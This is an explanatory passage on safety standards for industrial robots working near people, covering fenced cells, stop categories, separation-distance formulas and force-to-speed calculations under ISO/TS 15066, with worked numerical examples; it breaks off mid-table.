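# Speed, distance and force limits for robots near people, and whether AI should be supervised the same way

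## How were people protected from industrial robots, and why did the rules begin to change?

An industrial robot is a programmable arm with several powered joints that welds, lifts, paints, packs or assembles in a factory. For most of their history, these machines have worked behind fences and halted when anybody came near. Since 2006, the international standard ISO 10218 and its supplement ISO/TS 15066 have also set out how a robot may keep moving close to people, provided that its speed, its distance from them or the force of a contact stays within a limit. Engineers can therefore choose between a binary stop, which either lets the machine run or halts it, and a continuous limit, which keeps a measured quantity such as speed or force within a bound while the machine goes on working. People who supervise AI systems that work alongside staff face much the same choice, and for factory robots,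 committees have already had to set numerical limits.

### Inside a robot cell

A robot arm is dangerous because of its weight and speed, and also because a bystander cannot tell what it will do next. *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists unforeseeable changes of speed and position, and waiting positions from which the arm starts up unexpectedly. An arm that is standing still may only be waiting for a part. A US government alert from December 1984 describes how a robot pinned a worker against a steel safety pole after the worker entered its working range to do maintenance. The alert still appears in *Robotics*, a hazard page from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

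Industrial robots usually work inside a fenced cell, with a gate for maintenance and an opening through which an operator loads parts. The fence's dimensions are based on the human body. DGUV gives a minimum height of 1,400 mm to prevent people from climbing over and a maximum gap of 180 mm at the floor. A low fence has to be further from the hazard because people can reach over it. A hazard 1,400 mm above the floor must be at least 1,100 mm behind a 1,400 mm fence, but it can be directly behind a 2,000 mm one.

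When a technician opens the gate to clear a jammed part, a switch called an interlock triggers the robot to stop. The arm must be stationary before the technician can reach it. Designers assume that people approach at 1.6 m/s, so an arm that takes half a second to stop has to be at least 0.8 m from the gate. Where there isn't room for that, a lock keeps the gate shut until a timer runs out or the drives signal zero speed. The loading opening often has a light curtain instead, a row of infrared beams that triggers a stop when a hand or body interrupts one. A light curtain doesn't physically block people, so it must also be set back from the robot, and farther back if the beams are widely spaced.

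Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because a technician may still be inside when a colleague shuts it. Someone has to press a reset button outside the fence, which can't be reached from inside and is placed where there is a good view of the danger zone. The electronics check that nobody has wedged the button down. On car-body lines, where equipment blocks the view, workers hang locks on the gate switches while they are inside. DGUV advises against sirens and flashing lights before start-up, saying that workers find them annoying, stop noticing them and eventually dismantle them.

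Programmers, though, have to work inside the fence while the robot is powered. For this, the standards require a manual mode in which the arm moves at no more than 250 mm/s, and only while the programmer holds an enabling switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the programmer lets go of the switch or clenches it in fright. ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), the first part of that year's robot standard, explains that the speed limit gives people enough time to get clear or stop the robot.

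So the fenced cell already had a continuous limit, the 250 mm/s speed limit in manual mode, but safety did not depend much on it. DGUV notes that a manufacturer may leave this limit without safety-grade monitoring and rely on the enabling switch alone, if the risk assessment allows it. For a robot that works alongside people in production, the reduced speed must always have safety-grade monitoring.

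### Ways of stopping

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to avert or reduce danger, using a red button on a yellow background. There is one at every operating position and on the hand-held programming unit. Unlocking the button afterwards must not set anything moving; someone has to give a separate start command. A protective stop is triggered by a safeguard, such as the gate switch or the light curtain. The 2006 standard describes it as an orderly halt that keeps the robot's place in its program so that work can resume.

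IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, which describe how the arm comes to rest. DGUV explains which of them suit a protective stop. According to Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots*, ISO 13850 rules out category 2 for emergency stops.

| Stop category | What happens | Emergency stop | Protective stop |
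|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the drives goes off at once | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1 | The drives brake the arm under power, then power goes off | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | The drives brake the arm and power stays on | Not allowed | Allowed if a safety function monitors the standstill |

A category 0 stop is the simplest and seems the safest, but it wears the mechanical brakes because they have to stop a moving arm, and worn brakes work less well. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm and the brakes only hold it afterwards, which avoids this wear. However, a category 1 stop depends on drive electronics that normally do not meet safety requirements. If they fail during the stop, the arm may coast or even accelerate. DGUV considers this unlikely because the same electronics run all day, and a fault would usually show up in production first. A timer that does meet safety requirements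 cuts the power even if the electronics fail.

After a category 2 stop, the robot stays powered but must not move, and a safety function checks that it does not. This report calls that state a monitored standstill. The arm can then resume as soon as the person leaves. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2011), the British printing of that year's robot standard, lists a category 2 stopping function among the 2011 additions.

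### How sure a stop has to be

A safety function is a function of the machine whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Stopping the robot when the gate opens is one, and keeping the arm's speed at or below 250 mm/s can be another. Each must meet a required performance level (PL), from a, the least reliable, to e, the most reliable. The level depends on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. PL a allows a probability of up to one in ten thousand. The robot standards require PL d, which is between one in ten million and one in a million, unless a thorough risk assessment justifies a different level. They also require that no single fault can disable the function, which usually means using two parallel channels that check each other.

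In DGUV's example cell, the protection at the maintenance gate depends on three parts, each with its own dangerous failure rate: the switch (1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per hour), the safety controller (1 × 10⁻⁸) and the robot's protective-stop function (1 × 10⁻⁷). Together they come to 2.11 × 10⁻⁷, or about one dangerous failure in 540 years of continuous running, which is well within PL d. The emergency stop has a lower rate, 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, but this assumes that the button's single mechanism cannot fail if people press it no more than 6,500 times in twenty years, or roughly once a day. The figure would be unreliable for a workshop that used the emergency stop as its everyday off switch.

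The program that steers the arm through its task normally falls well short of this grade, so a separate two-channel system has to monitor the arm whenever people's safety depends on a speed or force limit. For a long time the industry thought the effort unjustifiable. DGUV credits more powerful microprocessors with changing that. Before then, a standard could hardly have let workers stand beside a moving arm, because nothing reliable enforced its speed setting.

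The integrator, the company that combines a robot, its tool and its surroundings into a working installation, is largely responsible for all this. A robot arm without a gripper or a task is not yet a complete machine. In Europe, the integrator declares that the finished installation conforms to the law and attaches the CE mark, even when the robot has no fence.

### From the cage to the shared workspace

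ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft the documents, and at least 75% of the member bodies that vote must approve an international standard. A standard is not a law, but in the European Union a machine built to a standard that the EU has officially cited is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A technical specification ranks lower than a standard. According to Robotiq's *how safety levels are decided for cobots*, its subject still needs technical development before the document can become a full standard.

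*Safety of Industrial Robots*, by Fryman of the US Robotic Industries Association and Matthias of the robot maker ABB (2012), describes the first industrial robots as large, powerful hydraulic machines with simple controls that nobody could fully trust. They were therefore caged to keep people out. Two 1992 standards made this practice a rule: ISO 10218, which Europe adopted as EN 775, and the American R15.06. The ISO standard dealt mainly with what manufacturers had to build, while the American one covered installation and use more fully. The 1999 edition of R15.06 added a task-by-task method of risk assessment. *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised* (Fryman, 2010) reports that the committee then used that edition to update the ISO standard.

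German figures suggest that accidents did not force the rules to change. From 2005 to 2012, DGUV counted between 138 and 377 notifiable accidents a year on robots and related transfer machines, of which between 3 and 15 were serious. The trend was downward, even though the number of installed robot systems rose from 126,000 to about 162,000. Some of the accidents involved people bypassing safeguards, which suggests that fences could be inconvenient, but the fences themselves worked.

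The pressure to change the rules was economic. Guards cost money, and so does the floor space a fenced installation takes up. Fryman and Matthias also point to batch size. Setting up a robot is expensive, so a conventional cell pays off when a factory makes large lots and seldom switches products. As customers wanted more variety, it was often best to automate only part of a job, with a person doing the fiddly work and a robot the repetitive work. Assembly was the standard example. A person can easily fit an elastic seal, which robots of that period mostly could not do, but a fence prevented the two from sharing the task.

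ISO 10218-1:2006 was the first edition to provide for "collaborative operation", which it defined as a state in which purposely designed robots work in direct cooperation with a human inside a defined workspace. According to *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, a robot had to meet one of three conditions: a speed of at most 0.25 m/s at the tool mounting, a dynamic power of at most 80 W, or a static force of at most 150 N, roughly the weight of 15 kg. DGUV confirms the power and force limits.

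Read literally, the requirement to meet just one of the limits meant that a heavy arm moving at 0.25 m/s complied no matter how hard it could press, though the standard also required a risk assessment.

Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center argued from crash tests that the rule was too restrictive and too general. They drove robots into dummy heads at up to 2 m/s, and the heaviest robot, which weighed 2,350 kg, at up to 3.7 m/s, almost fifteen times the permitted speed. Even then, the head-injury scores used in car testing stayed very low, but the forces were high enough to break weaker bones of the face. A single speed limit could not reflect how much the danger varied. When they simulated a head with no room to recoil, the force on the upper jaw at 2 m/s ranged from 1.2 kN for a lightweight arm to 23.6 kN for the heaviest robot.

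A single force limit could not suit every part of the body. In 2009 the research institute of the German accident insurers published provisional limits for fifteen body regions, based on a survey of the literature. BGIA (2009) allowed a clamping force of 220 N on the thigh and 210 N on the back, but only 65 N on the face and 35 N on the front of the neck. By those figures, ISO's general limit of 150 N was needlessly strict for the thigh and more than twice what the face could be allowed. ISO dropped that limit and its general 80 W limit from the 2011 edition of its standard because, DGUV explains, the limits have to differ from one body region to another. *Considerations for New Robot Standards* (2014) likewise calls fixed limits on speed, power and force over-conservative in many situations and not conservative enough in others.

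### The four methods of 2011

The 2011 edition replaced the fixed values with four methods for a robot and a person to share a workspace. An installation may combine several of them. The edition came in two parts, one for robot makers and one for integrators.

| Method | What the robot does while a person is in the shared space | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated monitored stop | Holds its position, with its drives possibly still on | Binary stop |
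| Hand guiding | Moves only when the worker steers it, at a limited speed | Binary stop (enabling switch) with a speed limit |
| Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) | Moves on its own, adapting its speed or position so that no contact occurs | Continuous limit on speed, tied to distance |
| Power and force limiting (PFL) | Moves on its own and may touch the worker | Continuous limit on force and pressure |

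The safety-rated monitored stop, as the monitored standstill was officially called at the time, removes the fence but still requires the robot to stay still while a person is in its workspace. Hand guiding lets the arm move, but only when the worker guides it by hand, like a power tool. *Safety of human-robot interaction through tactile sensors and peripersonal space representations* (2018) notes that under neither method do robot and person move autonomously at the same time, and describes speed and separation monitoring (SSM) and power and force limiting (PFL) as the real challenge. PFL also departed from the principle behind every earlier safeguard, which was to prevent contact, by treating contact as an ordinary event that the designer had to keep mild.

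Standards committees normally record established good practice, but Fryman and Matthias say the new functions were "not at this time based on extensive practical use" and that the experts were working out the knowledge and the rules together. They judged that the technology was ready for the monitored stop and hand guiding, but that speed and separation monitoring (SSM) and power and force limiting (PFL) still needed research and products. The edition gave only a very brief description of each method. Lasse Kieffer of the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots, who sat on the committee for the follow-up document, told Drives & Controls that the 2011 standards had focused on traditional robots.

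That follow-up was ISO/TS 15066. A committee with members from 24 countries began work on it in 2010, and ISO published it in February 2016. Unlike the 2011 edition, it included a way to calculate how far a moving robot must stay from a person and a table of the maximum force and pressure allowed on each part of the body. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) says in its introduction that the force values will probably change in future editions. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 adopted them unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), though it now allows the word "collaborative" only for the application, not the robot.

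A gate switch or light beam only has to detect whether the gate is open or the beam is broken, which a cheap device can do very reliably. SSM and PFL set continuous limits, so they need measurements that are trustworthy at every moment. Fryman and Matthias note that in 2012, the sensors suitable for safety use could detect only whether something was present in a fixed zone. A robot could slow down when a person crossed a line on the floor, but no approved sensor could measure how far away the person was.

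A continuous limit also has to be set at the right value. If a moving arm may touch people, someone has to know how much force a hand can bear, and a limit set too high can injure a worker even when every component works as designed. A binary stop doesn't require that knowledge, because the arm stands still when people are near. Its typical failure is an unnecessary halt, which interrupts production and, if it happens often, tempts people to bypass the safeguard.

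A robot with continuous limits can still be stopped. According to KANBrief (2010), a safe control system monitors all of a collaborative robot's movements and halts it immediately if its speed or force is excessive. Exceeding the limit triggers this stop, whereas in the fenced cell the technician triggered it by opening the gate.

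## How does a robot's permitted speed depend on its distance from a person?

Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), a robot arm works at full speed while people are far away, slows down as someone approaches, and stops if they come very close. A sensor repeatedly measures where people are, and each time a safety controller calculates how much room the arm needs to stop and slows it if there is too little.

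The calculation extends the one for a gate in a fenced cell, which multiplies the robot's stopping time by a person's walking speed. Without a fence, it must also account for the fact that the arm may be moving towards the person and that a sensor has to find the person in open space.

### The separation formula

The protective separation distance, S, is the shortest distance allowed between a person and a moving hazardous part of the robot. ISO/TS 15066 gives it as a sum of six terms, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) sets out as follows:

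S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person can walk before the arm stops. During the reaction time, Tr, the arm keeps moving as before while the sensor, controller and drives respond. It then brakes during the stopping time, Ts. For a person walking at a steady speed vh, Sh is therefore vh × (Tr + Ts).

Sr is how far the arm travels during the reaction time Tr. It equals vr × Tr, where vr is the arm's speed towards the person. Ss is how far the arm travels while braking. If it brakes at a constant rate a, Ss is vr²/2a, so an arm moving twice as fast needs four times the braking distance.

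C, the intrusion distance, is how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Zd is the possible error in the person's measured position, and Zr is the possible error in the robot's. Zr hardly matters, because a robot's controller measures its joint angles very precisely. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* (Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues, 2023) sets Zr at 0.1 mm for a factory robot and Zd at 100 mm.

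*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains that if the system does not measure how fast the person is moving, the designer has to use 1.6 m/s for vh. This is a fast walk, and the calculation assumes the person is heading straight for the robot, even if they are standing at a bench with their back to it.

The figure comes from ISO 13855, the general standard on how far a safeguard must be from a hazard. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), calls its approach speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience" but does not cover running, jumping or falling. SSM therefore keeps the arm from hitting people who walk, but someone who runs or trips towards the robot may reach it while it is still moving.

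### A worked example

The figures below are for a hypothetical robot. The system takes 0.1 s to react. The arm brakes at a constant rate and needs 0.3 s to stop from 1 m/s. C, Zd and Zr add up to 0.20 m, and the person's speed is unknown, so vh is 1.6 m/s.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s | Arm barely moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel (Sh) | 0.64 m | 0.28 m | 0.16 m |
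| Arm's travel while reacting (Sr) | 0.10 m | 0.03 m | 0 |
| Arm's travel while braking (Ss) | 0.15 m | 0.01 m | 0 |
| Intrusion and position errors (C + Zd + Zr) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance (S) | 1.09 m | 0.51 m | 0.36 m |

When the arm moves at 1 m/s, the person's movement accounts for 0.64 m of the 1.09 m, and the arm's for only 0.25 m. Slowing the arm helps mostly because it can stop sooner, which gives the person less time to walk. Reducing the arm's speed from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s shortens the distance by 0.58 m, and 0.36 m of that is the person's travel.

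Even an arm that is barely moving must stay at least 0.36 m from a person, because the person can walk 0.16 m in the 0.1 s the arm takes to react, and the allowances add another 0.20 m. At any shorter distance the arm has to stand still. SSM therefore includes a stop as well as a continuous speed limit, though a person can still walk into the stationary arm.

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives a separation distance of 1.17 m for its robot, of which 0.85 m is the person's travel. That sum includes only 0.1 mm for intrusion and position errors, so a factory would probably need a longer distance.

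*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a much smaller distance, 0.236 m, for a robot that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 ms and stops in another 100 ms. This figure excludes any allowance for intrusion or for the person's position. It also assumes a braking distance of 50 mm, but an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms covers 250 mm, which would bring the total to about 0.44 m. The example still shows that stopping quickly reduces the distance needed, since the person has time to walk only 0.17 m before the robot stops.

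A controller needs the same calculation the other way round, because it knows the distance and has to find the speed. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the formula for the highest permitted speed. With all the allowances gathered into C, it is:

v = √(vh² + (a × Tr)² + 2a × (S − C)) − a × Tr − vh

In the worked example, a is 3.33 m/s². The robot's speed limit is 0.65 m/s when a person is 0.80 m away and zero at 0.36 m.

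### Fixed zones or a moving limit

In many installations, the integrator works out two or three zones in advance, and the robot changes speed when somebody crosses a boundary rather than continuously recalculating its limit. With the numbers above, the arm could run at 1 m/s while everyone is more than 1.09 m away, slow to 0.25 m/s when someone comes closer, and stop when they come within 0.51 m.

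| Person's distance from the arm | Speed with three fixed zones | Highest speed if recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s (the arm's full speed) |
| 0.80 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.40 m | Stop | 0.07 m/s |
| 0.30 m | Stop | Stop |

The comparison favours fixed zones because it measures them from the arm. On a factory floor, fixed zones don't move with the arm, so the integrator has to draw them around every position the arm might occupy. A worker can therefore trigger a stop on one side of the cell while the arm is working on the other. A recalculated distance is measured from the arm's current position and accounts for whether the arm is moving towards the person or away.

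But fixed zones are much easier to build and check, because the system only has to detect whether a person has crossed a boundary, and an inspector can test each boundary by walking across it.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two working cells that fall between the two approaches. In each cell, a horizontally mounted laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot's speed falls linearly from full to zero as a person crosses the warning field, and the robot holds a monitored standstill while the person is in the protective field. This rule is simple enough for a safety assessor to follow easily during acceptance tests, though more elaborate ones are possible. The fields do not change during operation, because every configuration has to pass those tests.

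The best size for a protective field depends on how many people walk past, which the integrator does not know when setting up the cell. A large field leaves the robot more room to stop, so it can move faster, but passers-by often walk into it, and the robot has to stop and restart each time. People seldom enter a small field, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. When the load is heavy, the drive train, fixture and workpiece limit how hard it can brake.

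Bajrami and colleagues recorded people's positions with a camera over several shifts. The operators spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the rest. For one cell, the analysis supported reducing the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m while still meeting the separation requirement. The camera data only informed this proposal, which a safety engineer had to review, so a camera error could not make the robot unsafe.

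### What the sensors can report

In 2012, safety-grade sensors were limited to fixed zones. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers have since started to sell certified systems that track people in real time, following a 2022 specification for vision-based protective devices.

A laser scanner sweeps a beam through a single plane and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. A horizontal scanner near the floor detects legs but misses an arm reaching out above the beam, so the integrator has to allow for that reach in C. The scanner also cannot distinguish someone coming to work at the robot from someone walking past.

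A 3D camera measures depth across the whole picture, and software can then locate a person's head, hands and other points of the body. Bajrami and colleagues used one that takes 30 pictures a second and tracked 18 points on each person. Its depth readings sometimes failed at the edges of objects and on reflective surfaces, so the software had to fill in a value from nearby. Some research systems, such as the one in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, use learned vision models to find people.

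A 3D lidar also uses laser light but scans in two directions and returns a cloud of points, which software has to sort into robot, furniture and people. The prototype that Podgorelec and colleagues used could scan 292 lines once every two and a half seconds or 47 lines about five times a second. At the faster setting, it is more likely to miss thin objects such as forearms.

Sensor delay lengthens the separation distance because both the person and the arm keep moving during the delay. In the worked example, another 0.1 s of delay adds 0.26 m when the arm is moving at 1 m/s. Measurement error also lengthens the distance, so an uncertainty of 10 cm in the person's position adds 10 cm.

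None of these sensors can detect a person hidden behind a machine or a colleague. If someone could step out from behind a cabinet, the system has to act as though a person were already standing at the cabinet's edge, or the integrator has to add a sensor or a barrier.

*Implementing speed and separation monitoring in collaborative robot workcells* (2017), by Marvel and Norcross of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines the inputs to the formula. It treats speed and separation monitoring (SSM) as a function that an external observer system provides, so that system's delays and errors matter as much as the robot's own braking.

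Podgorelec and colleagues compared the distances required by their lidar system with those of a 2012 NIST test system that Marvel and Norcross helped develop. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 2 m/s, the NIST method requires 3.67 m of separation and the lidar system requires 2.97 m. The NIST figures imply a fixed allowance of about 1.15 m, which applies even when neither the person nor the robot is moving. A third system, from 2021, required 2.68 m, but it left out intrusion and position errors.

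### A trial with a lidar and a factory robot

Podgorelec and colleagues used a lidar system to control a FANUC arm with a reach of 1.83 m and a maximum load of 25 kg. The scanner stood to one side because factory ceilings are often too low to mount one overhead. For each scan, the software calculated the separation distance required at four speeds (0, 50, 80 and 100% of the programmed speed) and chose the fastest that the actual distance allowed.

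Scanning took 0.2 s, processing another 0.2 s and braking up to 0.512 s. Of the 2.97 m the system needed at top speed, 1.44 m came from the 0.4 s before the arm began to brake. The team used the worst-case braking time at every speed, so the system still needed 1.66 m, nearly the length of the arm's reach, when the arm was barely moving. It would have needed 0.84 m if braking time had shrunk with speed, as in the worked example.

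In twelve recorded trials, the arm moved towards a person at 0.2 m/s and had to stop at least 20 cm away. An overhead camera and a grid of dots on the floor independently measured the gap.

| What the person did | Trials | Kept more than 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Walked towards the arm at about 0.4 m/s | 5 | 5 |
| Stood still while the arm approached | 3 | 2 |
| Reached towards the arm with the hands | 4 | 2 |

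The arm never touched anyone. One of the three failures was trivial, with a gap of 19.9 cm. The other two, both involving hands, left gaps of 17.2 cm and 17.8 cm. They are more worrying because the lidar missed the hands entirely in one and detected them too late in the other. In a separate series with the person approaching at about 1.6 m/s, the speed designers should assume under the standard, only six of ten trials passed.

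These results come from a prototype with an unusually slow scanner, and a faster one would do better. But the test conditions were easy, because the arm moved at a tenth of its top speed and carried half a kilogram, so it could stop sooner than the calculation assumed. The formula was sound, but its guarantee held only if the sensor detected every part of the body in time. The software also merged two people into one when they stood close together, and Podgorelec and colleagues warn that somebody could suddenly step out from behind another person.

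### Measuring the person's speed

Measuring how fast the person is moving, instead of assuming 1.6 m/s, can shorten the required distance. In the worked example, the arm at 1 m/s would need 0.45 m from a person who stayed still, compared with 1.09 m. But the person may start walking just after the measurement and cover up to 0.64 m before the arm stops, so the system has to predict what the person will do over the next few tenths of a second.

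Parma and colleagues attribute frequent, unnecessary halts to the usual assumption of a constant approach. Their controller, which they tested on a ceiling-mounted arm with a camera, uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur if the arm braked now. It acts to keep that gap above 0.25 m, updates the prediction 500 times a second, and can also steer the arm slightly off its path.

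The method let the arm keep moving much more of the time, but it did not always keep the margin. In a test with a real person, the arm was briefly still moving towards them when the predicted gap was below 0.25 m, because they had changed speed faster than the controller predicted and the arm could not reverse at once. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing C to cover such errors, which would use up some of the space the prediction had saved. The assumption of 1.6 m/s is wasteful, but it holds however suddenly a person sets off, provided they do not run.

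### The 2024 edition of ISO 13855

ISO 13855 began as a European standard, EN 999, in 1998. According to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), the third edition appeared on 21 November 2024 and replaced the one from 2010. For SSM, the main change is a method for calculating a "dynamic separation distance", for hazards that move while the person approaches. Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025) gives the formula for cases where the person's direction of approach is unknown:

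S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the total time from detection until the machine is safe. If the integrator measures T, the integrator uses the longest of ten measurements. DDS, the reaching distance, replaces the intrusion distance, and Z covers measurement errors and other allowances, such as for worn brakes. SM is the distance the hazard itself travels. For the arm at 1 m/s in the worked example, SM is 0.25 m, the same as Sr and Ss together, so the total is again 1.09 m. SM also includes a term for a machine that is still accelerating when the person is detected. An arm accelerating at 5 m/s² would travel an extra 2.5 cm during the 0.1 s reaction time.

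The standard uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, but at short distances it uses 2 m/s, the speed of a reaching arm. With that value, the innermost distance in the worked example would be 0.40 m instead of 0.36 m.

The 2024 edition also defines "speed and separation control", a safety function that keeps the required distance by changing the machine's speed or its path. A robot may therefore go around a person instead of only slowing down.

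Robot integrators do not have to switch to the new method yet. ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for robot installations, has its own mandatory annex on the separation distance for SSM, and a standard for a particular type of machine takes precedence over a general one. ISO 10218-2:2025 came out three months after the new edition of ISO 13855 but still refers to the 2010 edition.

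## How is a limit on force turned into a limit on speed?

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) prevents contact, while power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but keeps it mild. The force of a bump depends on the person's body as well as on the robot, so a controller can't simply set it in advance, but it can set the arm's speed. The integrator therefore starts with the force that a part of the body may bear and calculates from it the speed at which the arm may move near that part.

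The integrator first lists the contacts that could plausibly happen. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) suggests considering workers who reach in by reflex, lean over to watch the process or pick up a falling part. For each contact, the integrator decides which body part the robot would hit and whether that part could get trapped, looks up the limits, calculates a speed and measures the contact with a gauge. If the reading is too high, the integrator has to slow the arm or change the tool's shape.

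### Impact and clamping

ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for transient and quasi-static contact. In transient contact, the robot hits a body part that is free to recoil, as when it bumps someone's upper arm in open space. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part against something, as when it traps a hand between its gripper and a table.

The table of limits, which DGUV prints in full, covers 29 points on the body in twelve regions. The limit for a clamped hand or chest is 140 N, about the weight of 14 kg. For an impact, both limits double to 280 N because the body tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one. The limits for the skull and face do not increase for impacts.

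Some contacts don't fit either category. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out that ISO/TS 15066 first defines contacts by whether the body part can recoil and later adds how long the contact lasts. Most collaborative robots now back away when they detect a collision, so they may trap a hand for only a fraction of a second. That contact is quasi-static by the first definition, but a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria treats a contact as transient if it lasts no more than 0.5 s and the person can then withdraw. Classifying the contact as transient doubles the permitted force.

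### From force to speed

The calculation simplifies a collision to two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, moving at speed v, and the other is the body part, at rest. The spring represents the tissue that the blow compresses. After contact, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is most compressed, so the force is greatest.

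*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* sets out the steps. The collision conserves momentum, so the shared speed at the peak is mR × v / (mR + mH), where mR is the effective mass of the robot and mH that of the body part. At this speed the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is ½μv², where μ, the reduced mass, follows from:

1/μ = 1/mH + 1/mR

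The reduced mass is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy is in the spring. If k is the spring constant, meaning the force needed to compress the tissue by a given distance, a spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/(2k) of energy. Therefore:

½μv² = F²/(2k)

v = F/√(μk)

When F is the limit for the body part, v is the highest speed at which the robot may hit it.

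ISO/TS 15066 describes the collision as fully inelastic, meaning the two bodies do not bounce apart. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call this highly conservative, since most real collisions involve some bounce. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* argues that the bounce is irrelevant. This is correct within this model, because the bodies spring apart only after the force has peaked.

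The robot's effective mass is the mass with which the arm acts in a collision at a given point and in a given direction. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as:

mR = M/2 + mL

M is the total mass of the moving parts, and mL is the load, including the tool. Halving M is a rough allowance for the parts near the base, which move more slowly than the tool. Researchers dispute how accurate the estimate is.

Body parts have effective masses too, which can differ from their actual weight. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, since people can't pull a leg away while standing on it.

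### The hand and the chest

Suppose an arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, so mR is 20/2 + 2 = 12 kg. The body values below come from ISO/TS 15066, and Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) reproduce them in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*.

| Quantity | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit for an impact (F) | 280 N | 280 N |
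| Spring constant of the body part (k) | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass of the body part (mH) | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Effective mass of the robot (mR) | 12 kg | 12 kg |
| Reduced mass (μ) | 0.57 kg | 9.23 kg |
| Energy in the tissue at the limit (F²/2k) | 0.52 J | 1.57 J |
| Highest permitted speed (v) | 1.35 m/s | 0.58 m/s |

The force limit is 280 N for both the hand and the chest, yet the arm may hit a hand more than twice as fast because a hand is light enough to be knocked aside. At 1.35 m/s the arm carries 11 J, but only 0.52 J goes into compressing the hand. The chest hardly moves, so at 0.58 m/s more than three quarters of the arm's 2.0 J goes into compressing it. This outweighs the effect of the chest being softer, which alone would allow a higher speed than for the hand. The chest can absorb three times as much energy before the force reaches the limit.

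The speed in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the person. If a worker's hand moves towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm may move at only 0.85 m/s. A hand reaching out at 2 m/s, the speed ISO 13855 assumes at short distances, would exceed the limit even if the arm were standing still. PFL cannot prevent this, because it limits only the robot's contribution to a collision.

The same arm could move at no more than 0.13 m/s where it might hit a face, which would make most jobs very slow. DGUV therefore wants the layout of the workplace to rule out contact with the head wherever possible, and says that the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. For instance, the integrator can keep the arm below the worker's shoulders and set its speed by the limits for the hands, arms and chest.

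### Why a sharp tool needs a lower limit

A force of 140 N produces much higher pressure from the edge of a metal bracket than from a flat, padded surface. The table therefore also limits pressure, which is force divided by contact area. Its lowest pressure limit for clamping on the back of the hand is 190 N/cm².

Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that for a small contact area, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area. Once that product reaches the force limit, a larger area doesn't raise the permitted force. For the back of the hand, the product reaches the limit at 140/190 = 0.74 cm², which is smaller than most fingernails.

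An edge 1 cm long and 2 mm wide has an area of 0.2 cm². It is allowed to clamp the hand with only 38 N, or hit it with 76 N, because the pressure limit also doubles for impacts. With 76 N in the formula, the permitted speed for a free hand falls from 1.35 m/s to 0.37 m/s. Even 0.37 m/s is optimistic, because the calculation assumes uniform pressure, and an edge usually presses hardest at its corners.

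*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* states that doubling the contact area from 1 cm² to 2 cm² allows the robot to move twice as fast. This can't be right for the back of the hand, because the force limit already applies at 0.74 cm². According to DGUV, a contact fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. A broad, soft surface may produce very little pressure and still overload deeper tissue or knock the person over.

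### Why clamping needs its own test

A trapped hand can't move aside, so the advantage of its low mass disappears. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* treats this as a collision with a body part of infinite mass. The reduced mass μ is then simply the robot's mass mR, and the limit becomes v = F/√(k × mR), with F as the lower limit for clamping. For the 12 kg robot, this gives:

| Body part | Speed limit if free to recoil | Speed limit if clamped |
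|---|---|---|
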